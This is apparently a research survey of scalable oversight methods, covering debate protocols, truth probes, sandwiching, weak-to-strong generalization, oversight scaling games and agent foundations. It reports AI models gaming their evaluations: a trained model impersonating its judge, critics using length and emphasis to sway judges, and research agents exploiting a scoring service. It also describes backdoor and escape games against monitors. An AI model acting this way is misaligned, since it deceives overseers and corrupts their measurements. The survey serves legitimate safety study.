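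Now suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims. One of them is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can defeat the argument without locating the flaw. He says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the one. This implies that the whole argument fails, which agrees with what he said earlier, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She then has to choose a subclaim, and it will probably be true. Bob gave it a 90% chance of being true, so he is wrong by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he will be wrong by at most 0.01.

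The main theorem in Brown-Cohen and colleagues has two halves. The first concerns an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim that comes up and who splits questions in a "stable" way. Apart from a small share of questions on which these conditions may fail, her average reward is at least

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever Bob does. The number ρ measures stability, with lower values being more stable, and the rules set r to 1/ρ.

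The second half applies to any Alice, honest or not, and doesn't require stability. For each Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most

p / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where p is the share of questions she answers correctly, and Bob can make η smaller by using more computing power. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds of splitting, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256. An Alice who is right half the time earns at most 1/512 plus η, so honesty pays better if η is small.

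Two details limit what developers can conclude from this. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. It shows that a suitable Bob exists and isn't too large, but it doesn't show that training will find him. Bob's size in the proof also grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims Alice uses at a time. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can use only a few.

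### Where the flaw went

Stability is the most important condition. Suppose someone tampers with the correct answers to the subclaims in any pattern they like, but each answer has at most a probability ε of being changed. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the answer to the original question then changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

For example, a claim might count as true if most published studies support it. If 66 of 99 studies do, someone has to overturn 17 of them to change the result. If they choose those 17 at random, each supporting study has only a 17/66 chance of being changed, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, overturning one is enough, and ρ is 50.

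The table applies the definition to several kinds of argument. The last column gives ρ³, which assumes that Alice splits claims the same way three times. This value indicates roughly how many debates developers must run before they get a useful training signal.

| How 99 subclaims support a claim | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 have to be true | 99 | 970,299 |
| Most have to be true, and 50 are | 50 | 125,000 |
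| Most have to be true, and 66 are | About 4 | About 60 |
| Most have to be true, and all 99 are | About 2 | About 8 |

The first row describes a proof, or any other argument in which a single mistake is fatal. Three splits produce 99³ final claims, which is also 970,299, so the debate is no better than searching the whole argument. The calculation with one flaw among N steps gave the same result. Obfuscated arguments have this form, as did the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano couldn't tell apart from them.

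The new rules therefore moved the flaw into the stability assumption, a more precise version of the "robust" arguments that Barnes and Christiano had said we could trust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones if the split is unstable.

Moving the flaw was still an improvement, because the new protocol usually fails more safely. An obfuscated argument could persuade the judge of something false under the earlier rules. Under the new rules, Bob can defeat any unstable argument, including correct ones, so people lose some true answers but don't accept false ones. But this could make the method useless for many questions, since Barnes and Christiano believed that the arguments for many important decisions are neither small nor robust.

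Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic. They hope that the questions people care about fall into two groups. Debaters could use computer-checked proofs to settle questions that depend on exact reasoning, and use debate for those that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. They leave open whether this works. A question about a new drug, for instance, might fall into both groups because it depends on many studies and also on one delicate piece of statistics.

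A second restriction is that Alice must be able to answer every subclaim. If she knows something only through patterns in data, she may have no argument for it that a layperson could follow and whose every step she can judge. Christiano had already come to see such knowledge as a serious problem for amplification, and prover–estimator debate doesn't address it.

The precise definition of stability also helped critics find and fix an error. The first version of the 2025 paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by using the separate probability that each subclaim changes, then joined the paper as authors. Everyone accepted the correction, whereas an objection to amplification could turn into an argument about what the proposal was.

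### Can anyone avoid the assumption?

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a successor in October 2026. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) object that prover–estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average across questions, and that Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's in a potentially complicated way. This dependence makes training harder because Bob has to keep adapting as Alice's strategy changes.

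In their version, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that the split is too sensitive, and if he is right, he wins at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the split, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose Alice falsely says that two-thirds of the studies support her claim. She must be lying about at least a sixth of all the studies, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a lie. Over three rounds, his chance of picking a lie every time is at least 1/64. About 190 debates then give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Bob doesn't have to estimate how the subclaims depend on one another, so the factor of 2³ᵠ disappears. Honesty is also the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does.

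If the rules require ρ to be around 4, Alice loses even when she honestly says that 50 of the 99 studies support her claim. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that rests on fuzzy judgments and would change if a single one of them were wrong.

They also proved that no protocol can avoid this cost if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it uses people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them. If the best way to split a question has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any such protocol needs a number of queries proportional to at least ρᵈ to find a flaw reliably. All earlier theory about debate treated human judgment as a black box. To handle unstable arguments, researchers therefore need to use some structure in human judgment itself, because better rules alone won't be enough.

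Christiano counts results of this kind as a victory in the builder–breaker game. This result came roughly six years after the first report on obfuscated arguments.

### What happens with AI debaters

The theorems don't establish whether current AIs argue well enough for debate to help anyone. Researchers have tested this mostly with short debates without repeated splitting.

Human judges seem to benefit somewhat from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people two-choice questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. With consultancy,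 in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement was statistically significant, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% that people would get by guessing, and the debate group started lower. The results for AI judges were more mixed than the title suggests. With no prior instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Two other models improved significantly after the researchers told them to hold certain beliefs.

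An experiment on programming and logic puzzles may explain such differences. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a problem and defend its answer, with or without a critic. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two.

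The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable beyond the first critique, so the back-and-forth may not have mattered here. The tasks also suited the critic, because it could often point to something concrete, such as an input on which the program fails, which it could not do with an obfuscated argument.

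Debate is meant for training, and a judge who copes with untrained debaters may not cope with AIs that were trained against that judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, it also saw a critique from a second copy of the model, which received a higher reward the less the judge believed the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them in either kind of training.

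Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its rewards kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With debate, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the 72.6% peak without a critic.

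The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later collapse could matter more, because on tasks without known answers developers wouldn't be able to tell when to stop training.

The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Even then it sometimes used bold type and emphatic language to sway the judge. The word limit is a less satisfying fix than the ones from the physics debates because it treats the symptom and may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake, which is the main reason to have a critic.

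In a shorter article, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton reply that the critic's honesty doesn't matter much, because developers will keep only the model's first answer and throw away the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defense attorney, who should make the strongest possible case regardless of the truth. This is a reasonable goal, but it differs from the one in the theorems, where honesty is the best strategy for both sides. Anyone who cites both the theorems and the training results in support of debate should say which version they are defending, since a lying critic is a failure in the theorems' version but normal in the other.

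A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues came closer to the problem from 2020. They trained the critic to assess whether a solution was correct, and it learned to do this well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its feedback too noisy. Whatever the cause, an AI that can recognize a wrong answer may still be unable to convince a weaker judge.

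Prover–estimator debate itself has had a much weaker test. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with one to eight billion parameters to use it on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover hardly changed from its starting point and often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim.

They blame a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn, and say the failure isn't merely a matter of scale. But they also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable feedback among their limitations, and any of these could explain the result. They don't regard the failure as a refutation. Since the debaters failed to learn even the basic game, the experiment couldn't test whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments.

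Researchers could test the stability assumption without training anything. They could collect claims that experts accept, ask a strong model to split each one in the most robust way it can find, have experts check the splits, and calculate ρ. Prover–estimator debate and its successor are widely applicable if most important claims behave like the 66 studies, but they will reject many of the answers people need if most behave like a proof.

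## Truth probes and weak supervision: testing fragments by experiment

The experiments with AI debaters used present models to test a plan meant for stronger ones. A critic of any such experiment can point to a disanalogy, a difference between the experiment and the situation it stands for that could change the result. Critics can always raise this objection, because nobody can experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet. The objection is worth taking seriously when the critic can explain how the difference would change the result, and it is most useful when someone can test that explanation.

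Between 2021 and 2023, researchers proposed three well-known experiments that each test a fragment of a larger plan. All three have since attracted criticism and follow-up work.

### Looking for truth without labels

In the ELK problem, people train a reporter with labels that may be wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels.

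The researchers turned a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and ran both through a language model. A probe, a very simple classifier, then used the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that each text was true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. To keep the probe from just detecting the last word, the researchers first subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts.

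They then trained the probe to minimize the average over all questions of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term rewards consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to one. The second rewards confidence, because without it the probe could satisfy the first term by assigning 0.5 to every answer. Neither term uses the correct answer. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

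Burns and colleagues argued that this would work because truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one option, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%.

The most suggestive test in the CCS paper put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to be reading information about the correct answers from the model's activations while the model was giving false ones.

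### Any yes-no feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, refuted the argument for CCS with a proof that takes only a few lines. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two terms of the loss are then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

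The loss is therefore zero whatever h is. Suppose h is 1 for questions that mention cats and 0 for all others. The probe then outputs "yes" for both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?", and "no" for "Are dogs mammals?". A probe can reverse its output when the last word changes, as the loss requires, without tracking the truth.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorem proves only that these bad probes exist, not that training finds them or even that a probe this simple can represent them. Their existence would be enough for the breaker to win in Christiano's game, but CCS was a practical method with good results, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

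In the first, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. The probes were meant to classify the reviews as positive or negative. Their accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50%, which is chance, while many of them distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" every time. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

The next experiment used a more realistic distraction. Each prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a third experiment, the prompt did not give Alice's view of the text in question. It only showed her answering wrongly whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and the right answer for other topics.

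These results have limits. A model trained to follow instructions was harder to distract, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times. They also couldn't be sure that the probes tracked her opinion, because a probe in the second experiment might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

The wording of the prompt affected the probes' results even without a planted distraction. On questions that invite common misconceptions, probes for one model did better when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. Farquhar and colleagues called the choice of prompt a free variable, because nothing in the theory behind CCS favors one prompt over another. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about amplification, but with CCS, researchers could measure the variable's effect.

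Finally, they compared CCS with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most and ignores consistency. The two methods' predictions agreed more often than those of independent methods with the same accuracy would, so the consistency loss apparently contributed little to CCS's results.

So the critics refuted one component, the explanation of why CCS should find truth. The original accuracy figures still hold. The idea that models contain information about what is true also survives, because probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of the critics' experiments. The critics avoided Duhem's problem of not knowing which assumption had failed, because their proof tested the consistency assumption on its own.

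Farquhar and colleagues also predicted that later methods that look for consistency would have similar trouble, because a model that can imitate people has to represent their beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent too. Collin Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. His critics thought there would be many, since a model can predict internet text better if it represents the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. This concern is a testable version of the human simulator problem from ELK.

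### Truth probes since then

The forecast has held up well so far. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair CCS by clustering the activations and normalizing each cluster separately, which should remove distractions like "Banana". It also pointed out that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, their last word, and then implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is truth.

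A later method looks for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test that the method's developers designed to make it fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than random guessing. The failure is excusable because nobody could have guessed this rule without labels, but it shows that the method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

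Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods, including CCS and probes trained on easy questions in the hope that they would work on hard ones. They argued that the usual test data were too convenient, and made them harder in three ways:

- They included features that are more prominent than truth. When they asked about the accuracy of statements from a fact-checking website, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.
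- They used lopsided training data. In one case 99% or even 100% of the computer commands in the training set were harmless, as one would expect if attacks are rare.
- They mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, to see whether a method would be less confident where there was no right answer.

No method did well reliably on any of the three. Combining several methods helped only in part.

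Probes trained on correct labels have done better. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked some well-known probes of this kind, from 2023, against a classifier given only the wording of each statement. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were right about 97% of Spanish–English translations, while the wording-only classifier scored 49%. This is hard to explain unless the probes had found something connected to truth. But when probes were transferred between statements that one number is larger than another and statements that it is smaller, the probe on the smaller model scored 7% and the one on the larger model 55%. Since 7% is much worse than guessing, the probe on the smaller model must have learned something that, unlike truth, reverses when "larger" becomes "smaller".

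The basic ambiguity also affects probes trained with labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes fitted only on cases in which a model complies with instructions about what to answer. Those data can't separate the truth from the prescribed answer, so the probe may fail even though a different simple probe could read the truth from the same activations. ELK had the same problem, because its two reporters gave the same answers on every training video.

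### Sandwiching: can non-experts supervise a model that knows more?

CCS was meant to avoid relying on human judgment. Research on scalable oversight tries to improve that judgment instead, by looking for methods that would let weaker supervisors oversee more capable AI systems. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to test such methods.

Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get the model to do the task well, without help from experts or their writing. When the non-experts are convinced that they have succeeded, the experts judge the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get only good medical advice from a language model. The model was trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on a great deal of outdated and debunked material.

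The non-experts stand in for people who have to supervise an AI that knows more than they do. The experts provide an answer key, which those people won't have. Researchers can use the experts' verdicts to improve a method over many attempts, but the aim is a method that non-experts can use correctly the first time without them.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified first experiment. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. One set of questions, MMLU, came largely from practice exams in many subjects. The other, QuALITY, was about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story.

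| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, pooling their answers | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did much better than either people alone or the model alone. They did this with ordinary precautions, such as asking about each option separately, restarting the conversation to see whether the model would repeat a claim, and requesting quotations they could look up in the story.

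### What the success doesn't show

Bowman and colleagues listed most of the weaknesses themselves. Participants couldn't retrain the model, as they could in Cotra's proposal, and no experts took part. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. People supervising a more knowledgeable AI wouldn't have this feedback.

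The researchers also excluded one of the five participants in each group. These two had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, so they weren't non-experts in the required sense. Excluding them was reasonable, but it made it harder to see cases where the assistant didn't help.

The confidence figures matter more than the averages, because in sandwiching the non-experts decide when to stop. With the model's help, the groups' pooled answers often reached the maximum confidence of 99%. Those answers were correct only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY, so a group that relied on its confidence would have stopped too early.

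The most important disanalogy is that the assistant wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Restarting the conversation can expose a model that makes things up, because it may make up something different the second time. A deceptive model could repeat the same lie. Researchers can test whether restarting still works by using a model that has an incentive to mislead, as one of the two AIs in a debate always does.

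Researchers still use sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who describe in plain language the software they want and leave the programming to an AI, and measures success by how close their results come to those produced under expert supervision. But sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, so it works on fewer tasks as models improve. Where the model outperforms every expert, researchers need another way to score the result.

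### Weak teachers, strong students

When suitable people are scarce, a weak model can take their place. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained strong models on labels produced by weak ones. A strong model might copy the weak model's mistakes, but the researchers hoped that it already understood the task from pretraining, the initial training on a huge amount of text, and that the labels would only need to indicate which task to do.

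They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 84%, the PGR is (84 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.8. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it scores as well as it would have with correct labels. A student with a high PGR can still make many errors. In this example it gets about one answer in six wrong, and the PGR can't be used to tell whether those errors are random or learned from the teacher.

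The results, for models from the GPT-4 family, varied a great deal by task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
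| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Using a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the answers themselves, without the preferences, added 0.1 to 0.2 |

Students almost always beat their teachers, which Burns and colleagues said was not obvious in advance. But the method did worst on the last task, which is the closest to real alignment work because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that simply training on human judgments would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

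### A list of places to attack

Burns and colleagues also listed the disanalogies they knew of and the assumptions behind the wider plan. In that plan, developers would use methods like this one to align a model that can do alignment research, and that model would work out how to align its more powerful successors. Critics can attack each item on the list separately.

| Component | What would count against it | Evidence in the 2023 paper |
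|---|---|---|
| The student won't just imitate its teacher | A student that can easily predict the teacher's errors copies them | PGR close to 0 when imitation was made trivial |
| The student doesn't need to have seen good answers in pretraining | Weak labels fail to bring out skills that the pretraining data never demonstrated | One encouraging experiment with images |
| The untrained model has no long-term goals and doesn't deceive | A model hides what it knows from its teacher | None |
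| The concept that the student learns holds up when developers train another AI against it | The other AI finds answers that the student wrongly approves | None, left for future work |
| The gap between teacher and student is moderate | The first AI that can do alignment research is too far beyond people | PGR on chess fell as students grew |

The first of these matters most for ELK. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, but the students in the experiment had not been trained to predict weak models. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. This may not be reassuring, because the mistakes small models make may just be hard for large models to predict.

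To test this, Burns and colleagues added a sentence giving the teacher's answer to each prompt, so a student could imitate its teacher just by reading. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the reward for confidence, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with it. Alice's opinion had a similar effect on the truth probes. Both tests are extreme, because a real model would have to predict people's mistakes instead of finding them in the prompt, but they show the direction in which the disanalogy biases the result.

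Another test kept the teacher's accuracy fixed and changed only the kind of mistakes it made. The student did much better than its teacher when the mistakes were random, but hardly better when it could reproduce them exactly. Human mistakes are often systematic, so a PGR measured with one kind of teacher may not apply to another. Burns and colleagues suggested checking this by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest current models.

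For the second component, they used a weak image classifier to teach a stronger vision model that had been pretrained without labels. The student did much better than its teacher, so the effect doesn't always depend on pretraining data that includes the answers. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examined hundreds of language model checkpoints and found that the effect appears abruptly during pretraining. This supports the idea that weak labels bring out abilities the student already has. It also makes the disanalogy more serious, because a superhuman skill may be missing from the text that a model learns from.

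### Nearly all of the gap

Later work mostly tried to limit the damage from bad labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proved bounds on the student's errors and found that the main limits came from the teacher's quality and the training objective. It advised against training the student too long, because the student then starts to fit the teacher's mistakes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained the strong model to recognize which questions it can answer, and avoided weak labels where they were likely to do harm.

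Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, then had nine copies of an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 search for methods that would raise the PGR on a set of chat preferences. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days on existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents' high PGR overstates progress on supervising stronger AI. The models were small, with 0.5 billion parameters for the teacher and 4 billion for the student. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw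 out the model's knowledge properly, but they note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and data.

The search also relied on a scoring service that nobody supervising a superhuman AI would have. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against those labels. Some agents abused this by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. On the mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often right, so it could do well without using the teacher or the student's knowledge. A high PGR is good evidence about weak supervision only if the method didn't rely on a shortcut like this.

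In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior that public benchmarks already measure. They contrasted these problems with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, which they classed as hard to supervise. An objective benchmark can rule out a bad method whose errors flawed human judgment may miss.

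One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, includes a CCS probe. The method gives less weight to examples on which the probe's verdict and the teacher's label disagree. The CCS loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two verdicts means "true", and the 2022 paper reported whichever reading scored higher. The agents' method instead uses the reading that agrees with the teacher more often. The probe is useful here as a second opinion, and the method doesn't depend on the refuted claim that consistency identifies truth.

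### How fast does oversight get harder?

Each of these experiments pairs supervisors with models across a particular gap in capability. To extrapolate to stronger models, researchers need to know how the result changes with that gap. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by having models of different strengths play against each other, one as the overseer and the other as an AI trying to get past it.

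They used Elo ratings, as in chess. If the overseer has a rating of E_G in a particular game and its opponent has E_H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points lower than the opponent wins one game in eleven. The researchers gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent, then examined how both ratings rose with the model's general ability.

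Next they considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so four steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed about 66% of the time. The last column below gives their estimate of the chance of success, using the number of steps that maximizes it, when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

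| Game | The overseer's task | Which side gained more from greater ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | The overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | The overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | The attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | The overseer | 9.4% |

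Ranking the four methods by these percentages would be a mistake. Debate has the highest figure, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win.

Engels and colleagues see the work as a small first step, and acknowledge that they told models to behave deceptively instead of training them to do so. They also assumed that the steps were independent, but if one overseer misses a certain kind of deception, the next may miss it for the same reason, especially if the two models are similar. Finally, they treated a model as trustworthy once its overseer had won a game against it, which is a large assumption when the game is finding one flaw in one program.

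Their trend lines may also depend on skills that have little to do with oversight. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because they were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models. The stronger models' advantage disappears once every attacker can write working code, so extending the trend line beyond that point would give the wrong answer even if the measurements were perfect.

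## Agent foundations: testing work that aims at clearer concepts

Researchers can score a method for weak supervision, even if they disagree about what the score means, but agent foundations offers no method to score. Researchers at MIRI made agent foundations their main focus from 2013. They wanted to understand what good reasoning and good decisions are before anyone built an AI that was better than people at both.

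MIRI called the central part of this work "highly reliable agent design". According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, the goal is to design an AI that will reliably pursue some set of objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined. The topics include how an AI should reason about facts it hasn't had time to work out, how it should decide when others can predict its decision, and how it could trust a more capable successor. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call this one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

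Agent foundations work is also unusually hard to refute. The AIs in many MIRI papers work by proving theorems, but critics can't refute the research just by pointing out that real AI systems won't. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that they almost certainly won't. He explained that MIRI's researchers imagined designing a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter, and studied whatever they still wouldn't know how to do. They rarely chose a problem by starting from an imagined disaster. They used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for it.

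Most unfinished agendas include a claim that some method would work if all its parts did. Agent foundations includes hardly any such claims. It depends almost entirely on the claim that its partial results, which are concepts and theorems, lead towards the goal.

### Cannonballs and the Moon

MIRI's best-known defence of this work is *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue on its website. It is set in a world with aeroplanes but no calculus or theory of gravity. Beth works at an institute where researchers are trying to work out how to get a rocket to the Moon, while Alfonso thinks the pilot can point the nose at the Moon and steer.

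Beth's institute studies how to fire a cannonball so fast that it circles the Earth forever, assuming a perfectly round Earth with no air. When Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon, Beth agrees. But she argues that anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She admits that the problem might not matter, because it is hard to know in advance which questions are important.

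Beth also defends the use of mathematics. If a simplified rocket is described precisely enough, one person can claim that it will do a certain thing in a certain situation, and another can show that it won't. Alfonso's design has steering fins and a pilot who corrects the course, so whenever Beth describes a failure, he can answer that his rocket won't do that. Yudkowsky had the same complaint about the free variables in iterated amplification.

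This is a good reply to people who dismiss a toy problem as unrealistic, but it is much weaker evidence that MIRI chose the right toy problems. Readers know that Beth's world was missing calculus and an understanding of orbits, so they side with her from the start. Someone in that world who studied the harmony of the celestial spheres could have given most of the same speeches. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that even the right theory was not enough to reach the Moon, because engineers had many other problems to solve.

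A critic can also challenge the assumption in Beth's main argument that people who can do the hard thing must be able to solve the simple, idealized version. Engineers have often built things that worked before anyone could explain them. Beth would reply that rockets leave less room for error than most machines, and MIRI and its critics have the same disagreement about AI.

### Logical induction: a target that researchers hit

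MIRI's most admired result is about uncertainty in mathematics, which ordinary probability theory rules out for a perfect reasoner. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so the reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. But it seems reasonable for a person or computer that hasn't worked out the digit to give the claim a 10% chance.

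Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose a share pays $1 if a particular digit of π is a 7, and a reasoner keeps pricing such shares at 30 cents. A trader sells one share for each of 1,000 digits and collects $300. About 100 of the digits turn out to be 7s, so the trader pays out about $100 and keeps about $200. The trader can repeat this forever, so a logical inductor has to lower its price towards 10 cents unless it finds a quick way to calculate the digits.

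The team proved that a computer program can meet this standard. Their shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), lists 12 properties that a good reasoner should have, most of which other people had proposed in previous decades. They designed their program to have only two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit, and the other ten followed from those two. For example, the reasoner's probabilities eventually settle down, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

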